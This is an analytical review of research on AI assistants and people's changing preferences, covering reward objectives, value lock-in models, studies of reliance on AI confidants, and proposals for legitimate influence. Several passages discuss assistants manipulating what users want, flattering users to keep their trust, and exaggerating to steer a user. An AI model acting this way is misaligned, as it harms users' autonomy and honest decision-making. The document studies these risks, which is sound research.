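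| Myopic reward | Leave her alone | She currently scores a year of teaching at 6 and a year of steering at −8 |
| ParetoUD | Leave her alone | Her new preferences score any steering below inaction |
| Privileged reward | Either | It depends which preferences the designer considers correct |

Some of these answers depend on details that seem irrelevant. If the orchestra had been worth 5 a year under her old preferences instead of 10, both real-time and final reward would favour leaving her alone, even though she would still have loved playing more than teaching. If she had bought the assistant a year later, her initial preferences would be those of a teacher, and initial reward would favour teaching.

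Natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all use inaction as a baseline. The injury would have happened whatever the assistant did, so the baseline counts all its effects on her preferences as natural evolution and treats them as legitimate. Natural shifts reward evaluates her future by the new preferences, constrained real-time reward rules out reversing them, and ParetoUD gives them a veto over any attempt to do so.

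This seems right if she discovered that she loves teaching. But suppose she became depressed after the accident and lost interest in music. If her scores were the same, the assistant would still leave her alone under all three objectives, even if her old self would have begged for help. It would do the same if a fraudster or another company's recommender had changed her, because the baseline removes only this assistant's influence. Under ParetoUD, the assistant would help a depressed violinist who was completely indifferent and scored every plan at 0, but not one who mildly preferred to stay in bed.

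Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the way a person's preferences naturally evolve may not be good for her. Keswani and colleagues, who studied people's choices about kidney patients, distinguish "legitimate" changes that a machine should follow, such as those that come from careful thought, from "illegitimate" ones that it might ignore. To apply this distinction to the violinist, a designer would have to record how she came to prefer teaching, and perhaps whether she still preferred it when the orchestra offered her seat back. A DR-MDP could include this history in its description of the world, but somebody would still have to decide whether the history makes the change legitimate.

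One compromise is to take a weighted average of the verdicts. Pettigrew argued in 2019 that a person whose values change should give some weight to her past, present and future selves. In the example, steering the violinist back scores best if her old preferences get more than about 48% of the weight. Her scores don't determine what the weight should be. Carroll and colleagues add that if she reconsidered the weights at every decision, she could end up with plans that contradict one another.

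### Objections to the model

An obvious objection to the baseline is that inaction often has no clear meaning. For a social media feed, it could mean showing posts in order of date, showing them at random, using a rival's algorithm or having no feed at all. Researchers who measure the effects of recommenders have used each of these. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. They reply that the concept still helps to analyse systems in theory, and that designers should be especially cautious about influence where inaction is hard to define.

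This reply works for the definition of influence but less well for objectives such as ParetoUD, where the choice of baseline determines which policies the system may use. Inaction may also do harm. If the violinist had relied on her assistant to run her diary for ten years, it would disrupt her life if the assistant suddenly stopped.

A sceptic could also say that Carroll and colleagues rigged Bob's scores. If he really gains 100 a day as a conspiracy theorist, perhaps the system should convert him, and if that seems wrong, the scores may be unrealistic. Carroll and colleagues answer that they chose scores a person might plausibly report in each state, since reward learning has to rely on such reports. Accepting the conversion also means assuming that satisfaction adds up over time and that scores from Bob's two states are comparable, and philosophers dispute both assumptions.

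Natural Bob could try to protect himself by exaggerating his scores. Over 100 days, he would have to score his first day of conspiracy theories below −8,900 to make inaction the better policy. But Bob the conspiracy theorist could then exaggerate in the other direction, and neither would have a reason to stop. The objective gives neither Bob a reason to score honestly, so we can't rely on honest scores to settle which preferences to serve.

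Another suggestion is to treat θ as part of the state of the world and use one reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues prove that any objective the designer chooses can be written this way if the state also records everything that has happened so far, but the designer still has to choose the objective. Assuming that Bob has one true reward function behind his changing reports wouldn't help much either. Present methods can't recover it from biased answers, so what they learn would still appear to change.

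Carroll and colleagues' simple examples are meant to prove that each objective can fail, not to show how often it does. They found no objective that avoids both unwanted influence and excessive caution. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose preferences change, even though they have no general theory of how to do it. Others conclude that preferences are the wrong target altogether.

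### Assistants that hold people to their past values

A later model applies the idea of outside shocks to a whole population. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give each simulated person a personal assistant. The person's values are V, the assistant's estimate of them is M, and E is the set of values that best suits current conditions. Leaving out random variation and the influence of friends, each step works like this:

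$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha\,(M_t - V_t) + w\,(E_t - V_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = (1 - \lambda)\,M_t + \lambda V_t$$

The number w is how fast the person adapts to conditions, α is how strongly the assistant pulls her towards its picture of her, and λ is how fast it updates that picture. E usually drifts slowly, but a technological breakthrough or an ecological crisis can move it suddenly.

As an invented example, suppose that V, M and E all start at 0, w is 0.1, and a shock moves E to 1. Without an assistant, the person gets 65% of the way to the new values in ten steps. With an assistant that has α = 0.4 and λ = 0.05, she gets only 24% of the way in that time, though she eventually gets all the way because M slowly follows her values. If the assistant never updates (λ = 0), she stops for good at w/(w + α), or 20% of the way.

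Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in and recommend assistants that adapt. They also describe a "trust trap". In their model, people use an assistant more when its estimate of their values is close, so someone can happily keep using one while their values and its estimate both become less suited to the world.

The model assumes that assistants pull people towards their past values, so it can't show that they do. It also assumes that conditions determine which values are best and that people learn to adopt them. For the violinist, this means assuming she is right to adapt to life after the injury, which is the question a DR-MDP leaves open. If a shock made people more distrustful, holding on to their old values might be better for them.

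### Do assistants change what people want?

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to an AI makes people more willing to do so again. In two experiments, people chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them a partner, regardless of their choice, for a five-minute text conversation. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a human.

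Most of the gap between the groups came from people who talked to a human and shifted towards wanting one. The share of them who wanted an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. About 68% of the people who talked to the AI had wanted an AI to begin with, and that share hardly changed.

A longer study with OpenAI provides better evidence of a shift towards AI. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Shi and colleagues randomly assigned them to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.) The changes depended on what they had talked about:

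| Topics | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Comparison with the impersonal group suggests that personal conversations caused the shift. But the personal and impersonal groups already differed by 11 points at the start, and random assignment would rarely produce such a large gap in groups of this size. More than 1,500 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were not included in the analysis, so people who disliked confiding in an AI may have dropped out of the personal group. The researchers adjusted for the initial differences in preference, but this can't fully correct for selective dropout.

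Changed beliefs may explain much of the shift. After talking to the AI in the short experiments, people rated it as more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. Someone who learns this has a new reason to confide in an AI, even if what she wants from a confidant hasn't changed. The study also relied on what people said they would choose and ended after 28 days, so it doesn't show whether they went on to confide less in their friends.

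An AI can also change people's beliefs in ways that Bob's friends would welcome. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A committed conspiracy theorist might refuse such a conversation beforehand but be glad of it afterwards, which makes him more like Diana than Bob.

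None of this shows that the systems had an influence incentive, because people can change through using a system even if its training never favoured changing them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, come closer to testing the incentive. They used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might distort people's beliefs, replace their value judgments or take over decisions that should reflect their values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

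In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. Sharma and colleagues also found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the riskier ones. Training on approval could therefore reward an assistant for making people's judgments for them. But the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, since they couldn't see what users valued or did afterwards. People who rate conversations may also be unusual, and some may like deferring to others.

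In a few conversations, users came back regretting that they had sent messages the assistant drafted for them. They now felt that the words weren't their own, and one wrote, "it wasn't me". A system that learned only from their initial approval would have counted those drafts as successes.

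## Proposals to replace fixed preferences as the target

In September, a history student with a year of her degree left asks her AI assistant to help her finish it, and to keep her going if she loses motivation. In January she falls seriously ill. In April, still weak, she tells the assistant she no longer wants the degree and asks it to submit her withdrawal form. She may wrongly believe she has missed too much work to catch up. She may be too tired to want anything. Or she may have realized, after three months in bed, that she only enrolled to please her parents.

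### Following her present wishes

A statically aligned system keeps pursuing what people wanted during its training or when they gave it a task, while a dynamically aligned system pursues what they want now. "What someone wants" can mean either, but ordinary requests often have the second meaning. For example, a reader who asks a bookshop to send her the bestselling novel every month wants the current bestseller each time.

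A dynamically aligned assistant would check that the student meant what she said and then send the form. After all, she is the one who would have to sit the exams, and a wish she has given up seems a poor reason to make her do it. Tomašev and colleagues add an argument about speed. In their model, if circumstances drift steadily, a person's values end up trailing behind them by this many steps:

$$\text{lag} = \frac{1}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

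As before, w is how fast she adapts, α is how strongly the assistant pulls her, and λ is how fast it updates its picture of her. At the model's default settings (w = 0.05, α = λ = 0.1), she trails by 40 steps, compared with 20 if the assistant had no pull on her. Raising λ to 0.5 cuts the lag to 24 steps, and lowering λ to 0.01 increases the lag to 220. In simulations with sudden shocks, recovery times also rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

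Flattery can hide the mismatch when an assistant falls behind a person's changing preferences, so she may keep using it. Suppose the assistant's picture of her is off by 0.5. At the default settings, she uses it 29% of the time if she sees the error clearly, and 78% of the time if flattery makes the error count for a fifth of its real weight.

Like the real-time reward objective, this target favours making people easier to satisfy. The student can withdraw by filling in one form, while getting through the exams would take months, so the assistant does better if the student stays discouraged. Supporters can reply that a fixed target also gives a system a reason to influence people, because the system does better if they go on wanting what it already pursues. That seems right, but it means either target needs a separate limit on influence.

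### Holding her to what she asked for

A statically aligned assistant would keep the form and go on sending reading lists. There are good reasons to want fixed aims, even though this sounds callous. Developers can test the assistant before release and expect it to have the same aims afterwards, and users can rely on it. It is also harder to hijack, because its target stays the same even if a fraudster, a rival company or the assistant's own flattery changes what the student says she wants. For some jobs, such as warning people away from buried nuclear waste, almost anyone who wants to change the goal probably has bad intentions.

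People also sometimes want to bind their later selves. Jon Elster's earlier book *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) takes its title from the story of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without going to them. Some people with bipolar disorder sign directives asking doctors to treat them in a future episode even if they refuse at the time. The student did something similar when she asked the assistant to keep her from quitting her degree. An assistant that gives in the first time she wants to quit would be useless for this.

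But Ulysses knew what he was going to hear, whereas the student was probably thinking of dull essays and rainy Mondays when she made her request in September. Nothing she said then shows whether she meant it to cover a serious illness, so a designer who wants the assistant to stick to her request still has to interpret it.

She could have written better terms, such as telling the assistant to make her wait four weeks before quitting or, if she fell ill, to consult her sister. Most disruptions come as a surprise, so nobody can list them all in advance, but a waiting period applies whatever her reason for quitting. Nobody knows how long the wait should be, though. Four weeks would outlast a bad mood, but not the effects of the Yogyakarta earthquake on attitudes to risk, which took more than a year to fade.

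### What she would want after full reflection

Some philosophers hold that what matters is what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts and thought them through. In 2004 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version for all of humanity, called coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, a machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. It would then act where those extrapolated wishes converge.

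The assistant would estimate what the student would want if she knew her chances of recovery and knew that the university offers a year's leave. If she would then want the degree, it should tell her about the leave before doing anything with the form. In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran report from their earlier research that false folk theories can shape students' educational preferences, and that correcting the theories changes the preferences.

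The case is harder if she has her facts right. Suppose she spent those months thinking about her life and concluded that the degree was her parents' idea. If she had stayed healthy, she would have graduated in the summer and might never have asked whose idea it was. It is unclear whether the ideal should include thinking she did only because she fell ill.

One reason to leave out her illness is that idealising is supposed to remove accidents, and the illness was one. Pain and fear may also have distorted her thinking. But if Dewey was right that people evaluate only when something is the matter, an ideal without interruptions would contain very little reflection. Accidents also prompt much of the thinking that nobody objects to. For example, she might have reached the same conclusion after picking up a novel by chance at a station.

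An illness can give someone a good reason to reconsider her life and also leave her in no condition to do it well. The ideal should therefore include the question the illness raised, even if she wouldn't have thought of it had she stayed well, but use the answer she would give when rested and informed. Paul's problem remains, because nobody can fully inform a healthy person about what a serious illness is like.

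The biggest objection is that reflection may have no single end point. The student might reflect after an illness and leave, or reflect after a good term and stay, and be equally well informed and consistent either way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution, for changes that come from learning or reasoning. They distinguish these changes from genuine value change, which comes from drift, a deliberate decision to live differently, or a transformative experience. After a genuine change, a person's new preferences are no better informed than her old ones, so more information won't help someone choose between them.

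A defender of the ideal can reply, as Yudkowsky did, that an AI should act only where different lines of reflection lead to the same conclusion. They would probably all lead to the conclusion that the student should know about the leave. But they may lead to different conclusions about the degree, and then the ideal gives the assistant no guidance on what she asked.

### How her mind changed

Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, says in her workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate value change. For her, legitimacy depends on how a change came about rather than on the resulting values, so a person can acquire good values illegitimately.

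In Ammann's examples, everyone ends up loving jazz. One man suspects there is something in it he can't yet hear and spends weeks learning to appreciate it, like Callard's student in the music class. A woman comes to love it because she has joined a cult that drugs and pressures its members. Another person picks up the taste from recommended videos, a case somewhere in between. Ammann provisionally judges these changes by how far the person directed them and whether she could have slowed, stopped or redirected them.

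Nobody manipulated the history student, but she didn't direct the change either. On a strict reading of the test, almost nothing people come to want because of an illness, a strike or an earthquake would be legitimate, and an assistant could resist much of what they learn from experience. It is better to judge the change by what she could do once it was under way, regardless of how it began. She is exhausted in April and couldn't easily question her discouragement then, but she might be able to by August. The assistant should therefore try to keep the change reversible, for instance by offering to apply for leave now and to discuss the form again in the summer.

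Sharma and colleagues turned a similar distinction into instructions for their automated search of Claude conversations. The signs of distortion include a user saying later that the AI "talked" them into a moral position, or adopting its moral framing wholesale and then rejecting it. The user also has to connect the regret to the AI, so crediting a therapist with a change of heart doesn't count. These rules are sensible for avoiding false alarms, but they would miss a user whom an AI had influenced so thoroughly that she never regretted it.

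With a test of legitimacy, engineers would at least know what to do with old data. Keswani and colleagues suggest reweighting a person's past answers after a legitimate change, and using methods that tolerate noise when she is merely inconsistent. They point out that this requires knowing the mechanism behind the change. The assistant doesn't know why the student changed her mind.

Critics can also object that a good process may have a terrible outcome, or a bad process a good one. If pressing a button would make everyone in the world peaceful, pressing it would still fail Ammann's test, because people couldn't steer or undo the change. Ammann accepts this drawback on the grounds that giving up the test would risk much worse. The drawback is easy to accept for a personal assistant, because the student loses little if the assistant refuses to reshape her for her own good, provided that it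 still tells her what it knows.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should aim to meet standards suited to its social role, rather than satisfy anyone's preferences. The people the system affects would negotiate and agree on these standards. For a general-purpose assistant, the target would be the ideal of a good assistant. Preferences would still matter as information that a good assistant needs.

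They think engineers already train systems this way without describing it that way. In RLHF, workers mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would personally enjoy it. A reward model fitted to those judgements is therefore a rough model of a standard for answers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant would, among other things, admit that it is unsure what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it would acknowledge that and not pretend to know the best answer. It would put a person's values ahead of her immediate requests when the two conflict, but let those values change through exploration, reflection or even drift, without manipulating them.

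Such an assistant's response would depend on the student's reason. If she thinks she can't catch up, she may be missing a fact, so it should tell her about the leave and find out which courses she could repeat. If she has stopped caring about history, it shouldn't treat her September self as the real one. It would help her compare leave with withdrawal and send the form if she still wanted it to.

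The answer may also depend on the role. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) gives the example of hospitals, where nurses may learn to focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, and doctors on diagnosis and treatment. Pooling their preferences would blur an important difference. Similarly, a revision app might reasonably stick to revision, while a personal assistant should also care about the student's health. If the university supplies the assistant, the university may lose fees when she leaves, so the standard would have to make clear whose interests come first.

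Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that people can use the negotiation to write harmful values into a standard. For example, a community that believes women who fall ill should leave university could agree on assistants that send the withdrawal form and never mention a leave of absence. Kazeev and Phan would set a minimum standard that no negotiation can lower, requiring systems to aim at competence within the limits of accuracy, honesty and the law. Their definition of honesty rules out strategic omissions, so the assistant would have to mention the leave of absence.

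An assistant trained only on results might learn to exaggerate the student's chances to get her back to lectures. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a constraint, so no benefit to her can justify a lie. The assistant could still choose what to emphasize and when to speak, as an honest doctor does.

Those who favour agreed standards can reply that not every bargain counts. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism requires principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and sick women could reasonably reject that bargain. Someone also has to choose the floor, and people would argue about that too. The two proposals fit together quite well, because the floor determines what the assistant tells the student and the agreed standard determines what it does next. It can be accurate, honest and lawful whether it sends the form or holds it back for a month.

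A more practical worry is that some people may be less able to take part. Li warns that negotiating standards could deepen existing inequalities, because it puts the work on communities and depends on their having the institutions to do it. People whose lives have just been disrupted by an illness or a flood may have the most at stake in how assistants treat a change of mind, but little time for a consultation about it.

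### Control over how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran's proposal is the most formal. They argue that systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so designers should decide which kinds of influence to allow. They describe preferences in four layers, which conflict for the student in April. She may want to rest (a short-term want), need a degree to work in a museum (an instrumental goal), think of herself as someone who finishes things (identity), and care about learning (a value).

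At each step t, the model contains the state of the world $x_t$, her layered preferences $\theta_t$ and her beliefs $b_t$. The system takes an action $a_t$ within an interaction structure $m_t$, which is how its designers have it present information and ask questions. Together these determine the probabilities of what comes next:

$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

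A DR-MDP includes beliefs in θ, whereas this model keeps them separate. If the student has only stopped believing she can catch up, b has changed but her intrinsic preferences haven't. The system still has to infer both from the same words and behaviour, so separating them in the model doesn't make them easier to tell apart.

The system tries to improve an estimate of her well-being over the whole trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. It may only use policies that satisfy five constraints, which Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences:

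| Constraint | Formal condition | What it asks of the student's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | $\sum_t \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$ | Avoid setting her layers against each other |
| Reflective endorsement | $D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ | Act so that she won't look back at the end and wish things had gone differently |
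| Bounded influence | $\sum_t \Delta_\theta(t) \le B$ and $\Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max}$ | Don't move her preferences far from where they would have gone |
| Epistemic integrity | $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})] \le \mathcal{E}(b_t)$ | Don't make her factual mistakes worse |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | None given | Keep her options open while it is unsure what she wants |

Here $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures disagreement between layers in the situation $s_t$, γ discounts later conflict, and $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures her dissatisfaction when she looks back from the final step, T. The term $\Delta_\theta(t)$ is the gap between her expected preferences with the system and those under a baseline policy, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the error in a belief that affects her preferences. The remaining symbols are limits that the designer chooses.

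An assistant under these constraints would correct any mistake she had made about catching up and suggest that she take leave rather than withdraw, but it wouldn't press her to finish the degree.

The condition on influence needs work. Suppose one good conversation leaves the student 0.1 keener on history for the rest of her life. The sum counts that 0.1 at every step, so the total reaches 1 after ten steps, and any lasting help eventually exceeds the budget B. Kanwal and Tran intend $\delta_{\max}$ to limit the speed of change, but it limits only the size of the gap. Because the formula compares expected preferences, it could also assign no influence to an assistant that was equally likely to make her love or hate studying. Designers could fix all these problems, and Kanwal and Tran call their formalism a sketch.

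The choice of baseline is a deeper problem. They suggest that in education it could be what a human tutor would do. If a tutor would have talked the student into coming back, an assistant that does the same has no influence by this measure. If the baseline is saying nothing, the same encouragement counts against the budget. Reflective endorsement may not settle the matter either, because the student could end up happy either way, glad that she stayed and graduated or glad that she left without a degree.

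Kanwal and Tran concede most of this. They say that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when someone is already on a harmful course, as in addiction, and that alignment stays underdetermined until somebody decides which changes count as improvements. They reply that designers make such decisions anyway, usually without saying so, and that a formal model requires designers to state them. That is an advantage, though it helps the people who inspect an assistant more than the assistant itself. They also think that the requirements should grow with a system's influence. A calendar app could just send the student's form, while an assistant she talks to every day would have to satisfy all five constraints.
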